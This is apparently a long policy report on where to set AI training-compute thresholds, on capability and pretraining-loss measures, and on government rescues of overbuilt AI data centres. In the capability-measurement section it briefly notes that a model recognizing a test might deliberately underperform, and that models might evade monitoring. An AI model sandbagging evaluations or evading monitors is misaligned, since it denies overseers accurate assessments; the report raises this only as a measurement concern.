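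Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models started a debate on this question on LessWrong on December 5, 2026. backslashN noted that the figure of less than 10^26 FLOP includes reinforcement learning and other work after the first stage of training, so it doesn't leave out a large amount of compute. backslashN applied this to Plan A, a proposal for slowing AI development internationally that would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. Plan A's designers considered publication safe because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If smaller clusters are enough, publication would help projects that inspectors aren't monitoring.

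Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about the compute behind leading models, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then cut the compute needed to a third, a newcomer using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. He guessed that a larger run, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic hasn't confirmed his estimates.

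The table converts his figures into chips, using the same assumptions about the H100 as before. Newer chips are faster, so a developer would need fewer of them.

| Training run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | H100s needed to finish in a year | Power for the 90-day cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP (Fable 5.0 with newer methods) | 32,000 | 7,900 | 45 megawatts |
| 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Fable 5.0 as first trained) | 96,000 | 24,000 | 135 megawatts |
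| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP (the postponed run) | 480,000 | 119,000 | 670 megawatts |

Nesov's reply gives good reason to keep monitoring large clusters, but it doesn't justify a limit as high as the one in the 2023 executive order. Even by his estimates, a cluster that trained Fable 5.0 in 90 days could have had just under 100,000 H100s. Someone repeating the work with newer methods would need a third as many chips, or less than a tenth as many if they took a year.

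Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters. With a limit of 1,000 H100s, a developer just below it would need about eight years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The November export rule already uses a lower limit, so the idea is plausible. But monitors would have to deal with many universities and ordinary businesses, and the limit would have to keep falling as chips and algorithms improved. Measuring it in total processing performance instead of number of chips would adjust for faster chips automatically.

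An overshoot would make a low limit more expensive to enforce, because many more organizations would own a thousand chips. After a bust, monitors might have fewer active clusters to watch, but they would have to look for people secretly building new ones from second-hand parts. One commenter, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that an agreed pause therefore couldn't last as long.

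## Where should regulators set training-compute thresholds?

A training-compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. Laws in Europe and the United States already use thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations (FLOP). Any fixed threshold goes out of date, because bigger budgets push more models over it each year, while better methods let developers build models just as capable with too little compute to reach it. A spending slowdown or overshoot directly changes how many models bigger budgets push over the threshold, but it affects training methods only through research.

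### What current laws use

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents | Applies since January 2026 |
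| California's SB 53, large developers | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Applies from January 2027 |
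| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Developers had to report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a smaller model that poses such risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines added a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose and its developer must provide basic documentation. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

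New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that tested whether a developer had spent over $100 million on compute. The governor's amendments replaced this with California's revenue test. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. They count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

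The main new proposal of 2026 is a federal bill. Anthropic drafted it, and it would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the bill would eventually cover ordinary start-ups.

### Efficiency moves the compute a capability needs

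Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and efficiency improves by a factor of a each year. After t years, the same capability takes 10^26 ÷ a^t FLOP to train.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
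| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 |

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed to train a model with this capability falls below the American thresholds almost immediately and below the EU's after 2.1 years. If it improves sixfold a year, the compute needed falls below the EU's after about 15 months. Someone with few chips would probably see slower gains.

A regulator who wants to catch a particular capability therefore needs a threshold that falls over time. But some regulators care more about the frontier, because nobody knows yet what the newest and largest models can do. They need a threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow, because with a fixed one they would spend more and more of their time on models that everyone already understands.

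### Spending moves the number of models above the line

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26, according to estimates cited by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
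| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

Their method starts from the total compute that the world uses for AI, which they assume grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in later years, to training released models. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. Since each of those models also uses ten times as much compute, every tenfold range of sizes contains about the same number of models.

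This gives a simple rule for other spending paths. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run uses M operations and the threshold is T, the number of new models above the threshold each year is then roughly:

15 × log₁₀(M ÷ T)

The next table applies the rule to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It assumes that the largest run in 2026 used 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Vladimir Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0) and that efficiency triples every year. By 2029, matching that model would take only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

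| Path from 2026 to 2029 | Largest run in 2029 | New models above 10^26 that year | Of these, within tenfold of the largest | New models below 10^26 that match Fable 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bust: largest run halves and stays there | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Shortfall: grows 1.4-fold a year | 8.2 × 10^26 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Trend: grows 4-fold a year | 1.9 × 10^28 | 34 | 15 | 14 |
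| Overshoot: grows 6-fold a year | 6.5 × 10^28 | 42 | 15 | 14 |

The last column is the same on every path because it depends only on efficiency. Under a bust, the law would cover three new models and miss 14 that are as capable as the best of 2026. Regulators might conclude from the small number of reports that the danger had passed. Under an overshoot, they would receive 42 reports, 27 of them on models well behind the leaders.

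Spending probably affects efficiency too. If a shortfall cut the yearly gain to 1.9-fold, only about five such models would fall below the threshold in 2029. If an overshoot raised it to sixfold, about 28 would. An overshoot could therefore worsen both errors, giving regulators more models to supervise while leaving a larger number of capable models below the threshold.

These counts are rough. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so the number of models below the threshold could be higher. They also warn that some models above a threshold may not fall under the corresponding law, for example because the developer releases them only in China. The pattern comes from years before reasoning models, when developers put most of their training compute into the first stage of training.

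### Most Claude models of 2026 fall below 10^26

The forecast also relies on outside estimates of training compute, which have turned out to be too high for Anthropic. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, even counting reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does.

Unless SB 53 counts some compute that Anthropic left out, those models are not frontier models under the law, so it does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases one, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Nesov guessed that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0 fell below the threshold, while the Mythos and Fable models and probably Opus 5.5 were above it.

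Anthropic probably still falls under SB 53, which applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. But a rival that kept every run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would escape the law completely, even with billions of dollars in revenue. A spending shortfall would make that more likely, since companies would have less money for very large runs and could still improve their models with better methods.

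When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, lawmakers had reason to expect its 10^26 FLOP threshold to cover more models over time. The researcher Ethan Mollick had written early that year that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger.

The EU's lower threshold probably covers most of these models, though Anthropic has said that many used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and hasn't published individual figures. The disclosure also weakens part of Sacks's case against the federal bill. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times that threshold.

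His worry about small companies is more convincing. In the earlier rental example, a final training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $19 million, or $3.5 million after a severe bust. Even without a bust, if compute per dollar kept improving 1.4-fold a year, the cost would fall in three years to about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommend using training compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Evaluations would then determine which precautions each model needs.

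The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, when the model doesn't exist and nobody can test it. The estimate also takes little work, outsiders can check it against chips and electricity, and developers with high estimates can usually afford to comply. Heim and Koessler expected that regulators would have to update the threshold and also considered thresholds for particular fields, such as biology.

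Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for thresholds like these. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, within a year and with less than a twentieth as many parameters. If governments insisted on compute thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to adjust as the distribution of new models changed and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

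Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws built around ever-larger pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) could miss gains from reasoning models. Training-compute thresholds don't count the operations a model uses to answer questions.

Hooker's evidence is a strong argument against leaving a threshold fixed or treating models below it as safe. It is a weaker objection to Heim and Koessler's proposal, which uses the threshold as a filter, because a filter can flag some harmless models as long as the next step takes little effort. Harmful models that fall below the threshold are a bigger problem, and only a lower threshold or some other test would catch them.

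### Revising the number on a schedule

Legislators could write a falling threshold into law. If efficiency triples every year, they would have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year to keep up. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years and, by the earlier rule, would cover about 21 more models a year.

But nobody knows the right rate. If efficiency actually improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If it improved 1.9-fold, the threshold would be about four times too low. A threshold in effective compute (operations times efficiency) has the same problem, because estimates of threefold and tenfold yearly gains give effective-compute figures that differ 37-fold after three years.

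Regular review lets regulators adjust a threshold without committing to a rate of change in advance. The European Commission can change its threshold in response to better algorithms or hardware without a new law, and Kumar and Manning note that it can either raise or lower it. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. If efficiency triples each year, a two-year delay leaves a threshold nine times too high.

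Reviewers should track efficiency and spending separately. After a spending bust, fewer models would exceed the threshold, and companies would probably ask for lighter rules. Neither would justify raising the threshold, because the compute needed for a dangerous capability would still be falling.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

Regulators could also cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. An agency could plan its staffing around this forecast. In a slowdown, the threshold would stop rising, so the rule would still cover the leading models.

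In an overshoot, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run rises quickly and exempts models that are still dangerous. If the largest run grew from 3 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's postponed run, the threshold would rise from 3 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. He estimates that someone using newer methods could match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 FLOP. The old threshold would have covered that model, but the new one would exempt it because another company had trained a bigger one.

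The rule also requires accurate compute figures for the largest training run, which developers often keep secret. Small developers would have trouble predicting whether the rule covered them. The rule works well for deciding which models inspectors should study first, but it shouldn't end a developer's duties for a model that already has a dangerous capability.

### Testing the company instead of the model

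A rule could apply to every important model from a company above a certain size. It would cover large developers that train highly capable models with relatively little compute, and exempt small firms that cross a compute threshold.

Revenue is easy to check, but it's a poor guide to what a developer is building. A revenue threshold would miss a start-up that has raised billions and sells nothing. In a bust, a developer could lose its customers and become exempt while still owning a dangerous model. SB 53 uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which delays the exemption but doesn't prevent it.

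A threshold based on compute spending would cover start-ups without revenue, but the amount of compute it corresponds to would change with chip prices. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million rents enough H100 time for about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a bust cut the rent to $0.50 an hour, the same money would pay for 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. A dollar threshold therefore becomes looser after a bust, when cheap chips let more people train large models, and stricter during a shortage, when each operation costs more.

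California and New York would gain more from changing how they combine their two tests. At present a developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. If exceeding either one triggered some basic duties, a rich company couldn't avoid them by keeping its training runs small, nor could a poor one by having no sales. The compute threshold would still need regular revision.

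### Measuring capability directly

A capability index measures what a finished model can do, so it avoids most of the problems with spending and efficiency. On one scale Epoch AI has used for its index, the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, with a different scale. A law would have to specify which version applies, who runs the tests and how much thinking time a model gets. The index would also need new benchmarks regularly, because it can't separate two models that both solve nearly every problem. Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

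A general capability score doesn't show whether a model can evade the people monitoring it or help someone make a weapon. Developers also learn the score only after paying for training, and a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly. Regulators would still want an estimate before training, which compute can provide, so compute and capability tests are more useful together than either alone.

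### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure partway between compute and capability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained further to be an assistant.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

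Pretraining loss reflects improvements in data and pretraining methods, which a count of operations does not. A model that predicts equally well with a third of the compute has the same loss. Loss also shows a sudden change that compute figures might have missed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.70 would take more than nine years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one.

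Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposed that developers agree on limits in terms of loss "and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI tested the models on little text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change comes from how OpenAI measured it.

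### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but argued against using loss alone as a limit.

His first objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
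| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

Second, developers can change the measured loss without changing what the model can do. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) describes Kaplan's point that the result depends on how a developer arranges training and formats the test. Comparing companies is harder still because each measured loss on its own code, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the curves. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits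 it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided both companies used the same passage and neither had trained on it.

Kaplan's third objection is that a loss limit might lead developers to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which could make the models less safe. A limit on total training compute has less of this problem if it counts reinforcement learning, as SB 53 does.

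A compute shortage could push developers in the same direction even if regulators set no limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for about a year, companies prioritized later training and serving customers over pretraining because they were short of chips. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning models arrived in between. In another shortage, loss could again stay nearly flat while capabilities rose, so regulators who watched only loss would underestimate progress.

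Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also asked for other measurements. Kaplan instead proposes a capability score after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use.

Few smaller developers could afford auditors and tests on that scale, so there is good reason to keep a cheap first filter. A regulator could require a short notice of any planned run above 10^25 FLOP and of any major model from a company above a revenue or spending threshold, then use capability tests to decide which developers have further duties. Under an overshoot, the regulator would receive many more notices, but most of the start-ups that Sacks worries about would only have to file the notice.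 After a bust, the revenue or spending threshold would still cover a large developer whose runs had shrunk, as long as its duties didn't lapse in the first year of poor sales.

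## Would governments rescue overbuilt AI infrastructure, and on what terms?

The US government would probably refuse an open rescue if a bust hurt only AI companies and their investors. Officials have ruled one out, and the idea has vocal opponents on the left and the right. Some kind of rescue would become likely if the bust threatened banks, insurers and pension funds, and it would probably protect lenders first. Debate over the terms has mostly been about what taxpayers should get for their money, and much less about whether a rescued developer should have to build AI more safely.

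### Forms of public support

Governments can pay for AI infrastructure in several ways, some of which hardly look like spending:

| Form | What the government does | Position in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loans and loan guarantees | Lends money, or promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't | A $1 billion federal loan supports the restart of a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres |
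| Tax credits and exemptions | Collects less tax from companies that build | About forty states offer subsidies for data centres |
| Equity stakes | Takes shares in a company | The government has owned about a tenth of the chip maker Intel since August 2025, and is discussing stakes in AI developers |
| Purchase commitments | Promises to buy electricity, computing or services | A July 2025 executive order encourages them |
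| Emergency lending | Lends during a panic, usually through the central bank | None for AI so far |
| Public power or land | Supplies electricity or sites | The same order offers preferential access to federal land |

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali 2026) describes the order and the state subsidies. In Missouri, a data centre that costs $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales tax. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* describes the nuclear loan, which is for the Three Mile Island plant, and also lists the government's help in selling American AI abroad. Canada has gone further in supporting a single developer. In December 2024 it promised Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing from a new Canadian data centre.

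All this support encourages building, while a rescue would come after companies had built too much. But governments could use the same tools for a rescue, and officials could present it as a continuation of existing policy.

Some rescues involve no payment. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, explains the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as Congress's 2008 rescue of the banks, and covert ones, such as letting a dominant company buy a failing rival when competition law would normally forbid it. US airlines got an overt bailout in 2001 and then years of lenient merger decisions. A cloud giant could benefit from similar leniency if it took over a bankrupt neocloud's data centres.

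### The "backstop" remark

The public argument began on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She said a federal guarantee could lower borrowing costs and let OpenAI borrow more against its assets, according to Storyboard18. After widespread criticism, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her choice of words had "muddied the point".

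David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that if one company failed, others would take its place (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). Two days after Friar's remark, unnamed officials told reporters that the administration was not considering the idea (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

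In a letter of October 27, OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of help, proposing that the administration work with Congress to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). If a credit of that size covered the full cost of a $10 billion data centre, the Treasury would give up $3.5 billion whether or not the project failed, whereas a guarantee would cost nothing at first but perhaps much more later.

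Senator Elizabeth Warren accepted in a letter that credits and guarantees can be good ways to support critical industries, but she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public share its losses (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

Sacks's own position also became less clear. Within weeks he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* treats this as an early argument for a bailout, though he may only have been arguing for lighter regulation. Either way, a government that believed a reversal would risk recession might well struggle to keep a promise of no bailout.

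### Shares for the public

In June 2026 the discussion moved from guarantees to ownership. President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of making the public partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI proposed donating shares to a public wealth fund. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted something larger and that Anthropic was staying out.

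By July, Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. OpenAI's 5% would be worth $42 billion at the $840 billion valuation the Open Markets Institute gives. A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake.

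A donation of shares gives the company no money, so it isn't a rescue, but it could make one more likely. If OpenAI failed, the government would lose $42 billion that it had described as belonging to the public, and OpenAI could ask for help on the grounds that this would protect citizens' savings. Hightower (2026) makes this accusation more bluntly in *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout*.

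In the autumn, Trump still had not ruled out government stakes in AI companies. Asked about OpenAI and Anthropic, he told *TIME* "I might", and he also threatened penalties for AI agents that go rogue (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Conservatives also objected. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, argued that government stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, urged Democrats to oppose any bailout of the industry.

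### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

While politicians discussed public backstops, Nvidia was in talks in July 2026 to provide a private one. It would guarantee about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio, which SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is developing. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, explains that OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so the guarantee would let lenders base their interest rate on Nvidia's credit instead. The $250 billion would cover the lease and construction debt. Financing for the chips, which OpenAI would buy from Nvidia, was being discussed separately.

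Within a month, Nvidia had cut its commitment to less than $120 billion. The guarantee of up to $105 billion described earlier falls within that limit. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, reports that the commitment would now cover only the first phase, about 5 gigawatts, and that the companies would consider the rest later. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that the original plan had made Nvidia's investors very nervous.

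Private guarantors can therefore be more careful than governments, because their shareholders react to a bad guarantee before anything has gone wrong, whereas taxpayers have no shares to sell. But Nvidia had a reason to be too generous, since the building would house its own chips.

The project isn't entirely private either, because the government controls the site's power supply. The government could attach conditions to the electricity without guaranteeing any of the debt.

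### What a public guarantee would cost

A loan guarantee can cost the government little for years and then a lot in a bust. Suppose the government guarantees $100 billion of data-centre loans and the chance of a bust is 5% each year. If borrowers default on half of that debt in a bust and lenders recover 40% of the defaulted amount, the government has to cover the remaining $30 billion.

1. Defaults come to $50 billion, and the government pays the unrecovered 60%, or $30 billion.
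2. The expected cost is 5% of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion a year.
3. In most years the government pays nothing. If it charges borrowers a fee of 1% a year, it even reports a profit of $1 billion.

The fee would have to be 1.5% to break even. Averages also leave out timing. The whole $30 billion would fall due in a recession, when tax revenue was down and other industries wanted help.

The guarantee would also let companies build more. If lenders finance 70% of a data centre, a developer with $3 billion of its own can build $10 billion worth. If a guarantee persuades them to finance 90%, the same developer can build $30 billion worth. Friar mentioned this as an advantage, but for anyone worried about overbuilding, it is the main problem with guarantees offered before a bust.

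A private guarantee can also lead to requests for a government rescue. If Nvidia had to pay for data centres in Ohio just as its chip sales collapsed, lenders might ask the government to support Nvidia.

### The case for a rescue

The most persuasive reason for a rescue is financial contagion. Many of the lenders behind AI data centres invest ordinary people's savings, through pension funds, life insurance and retirement accounts. Ramzanali gives the example of an $8 billion data centre being built for Anthropic. Trouble at Anthropic would affect the project's builders (Hut 8 and Fluidstack), the banks financing it (J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs), and Google, which guarantees the financing, invests in Anthropic and sells it computing.

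A fall in share prices could also reduce consumer spending by making households poorer. The seven largest technology companies made up 35% of the US stock market when Ramzanali wrote, and he cites an estimate that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash could destroy over $20 trillion of household wealth.

In the report Scherer wrote, the Open Markets Institute argues that technology companies differ from banks. When a large bank goes bankrupt, customers lose access to the money they need for wages and bills, so the damage spreads within days. AI companies such as CoreWeave don't hold deposits, so Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while it renegotiates its debts, should work for them. They also employ relatively few people. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors alone had in 2008.

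This is a good argument against rescuing AI companies, but not against helping the institutions that lent to them. If insurers had to sell bonds all at once, bond prices could fall for every holder, and the central bank might lend to stop the panic. In 2008 the Federal Reserve could rescue the insurer AIG on its own authority. Since 2010 the law has required its emergency programmes to be open to a broad group of borrowers and barred it from creating one to save a single company, so an explicit rescue of OpenAI would probably need a vote in Congress.

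The second argument for a rescue is national security. The US government saved Lockheed in 1971 because it was the country's largest defence contractor, and Friar said that officials saw AI as a strategic asset. The Open Markets Institute replies that language models are too unreliable for military use and have no clear route to profit. Both objections looked stronger early in 2026, before OpenAI's agents became much better at research and Anthropic had a profitable quarter.

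Even if AI is vital to national security, not every AI company is. A bankrupt developer's chips, models and many of its staff would remain, and the government could buy services from whoever took them over. Security officials would have most reason to fear a disorderly bankruptcy, in which guards and engineers leave while creditors look for a buyer for the model weights. They could prevent that by paying to keep the company running under court supervision, without rescuing its shareholders.

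### The case against

A rescue creates moral hazard, meaning that people take bigger risks when someone else will cover their losses. In November 2025 Warren described the pattern as taking on debt, making risky bets and then demanding a bailout "so the economy does not crash" (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). The effect starts before any rescue, because lenders who expect one charge reckless companies less interest, and those companies then build more. Because chips lose value quickly, the same companies might soon need rescuing again.

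Rescues can also entrench the largest companies. In 2008 and early 2009, JPMorgan Chase absorbed Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo merged with Wachovia. Officials encouraged or helped negotiate some of these deals. Those three buyers and Citigroup are now the four largest US banks. After an AI bust, officials in a hurry would probably turn to the companies with cash as buyers, and those are mostly hyperscalers.

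Scherer warns in particular about a recession that starts outside the AI industry, such as one caused by a war or a cryptocurrency collapse. AI companies could then present themselves as innocent victims and ask for a bridge loan, even if they had been overspending for years.

### How governments set conditions in 2008 and 2009

Banks got generous terms in the 2008 rescues. To arrange the sale of Bear Stearns to JPMorgan that March, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York took on the risk of about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's assets. In October, the Treasury offered the large banks money on standard terms, including limits on dividends and executive pay, but at first it didn't require them to report how they used the money.

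The pay limits had large gaps. The law banned new "golden parachutes" (big payments to departing executives) but let executives collect those already in their contracts. AIG paid more than $165 million in retention bonuses months after its rescue. Congress tightened the limits in February 2009, and that June ten large banks repaid $68 billion, which released them from the restrictions.

The government was much tougher on the car makers. General Motors and Chrysler got emergency loans in December 2008 on condition that they produce plans to become viable. In March 2009 the new administration rejected both plans and gave Chrysler 30 days and General Motors 60 to produce better ones. It also forced out General Motors' chief executive, though he left with $20 million. Both companies then went through bankruptcies that the government had arranged in advance and financed. These took weeks, and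 the old shareholders of General Motors lost almost everything.

Scherer opposes bailouts, and his account stresses their failures. Defenders point out that the Treasury got back more than the roughly $245 billion it invested in banks. The Treasury lost about $11 billion on General Motors, so strict conditions didn't guarantee taxpayers a better return, though they did change how the company worked.

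Officials could be strict with the car makers because they were willing to let the companies go bankrupt and had time to wait for a second plan. They were unwilling to let the banks go bankrupt and had no time to wait. In 2023 regulators decided over a single weekend to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. If an AI rescue happened that quickly, officials would have to use conditions written in advance.

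Europe has a more routine way of setting conditions, because the European Commission must approve large state aid. When Germany nationalized the gas importer Uniper in 2022, the Commission required Uniper to sell several businesses and Germany to reduce its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028.

### Safety conditions a rescue could carry

Proposals for an AI bust mostly ask for other things. Ramzanali argues that any relief should come with comparable public benefits, such as shares for the government. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, asked what the public should expect in return for its support (Wheeler, 2025, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*). Safety conditions would be one answer:

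| Condition | What the company would have to do | How the government could enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audits | Let outside experts examine its unreleased models, safeguards and internal use of AI | Pay the loan in instalments, each after a satisfactory audit |
| Incident reporting | Report dangerous model behaviour and security breaches within days | Demand early repayment if the company hides an incident |
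| Weight security | Meet a set standard of protection and ask permission before transferring weights | Take the weights as collateral, so that nobody can sell them without consent |
| Reserved compute | Set aside part of its chips for public and safety research | Write the share into the lease or loan and measure its use |

Audits take too long for a company that is about to miss a payment. METR, for example, spent eleven weeks assessing AI research at Anthropic. A government could get around this by lending in instalments. A $20 billion loan could start with $2.5 billion immediately, followed by seven equal quarterly payments, each made only if auditors had found no serious failure. Officials would have to be ready to withhold a payment, which would be easier if they had also planned for an orderly bankruptcy.

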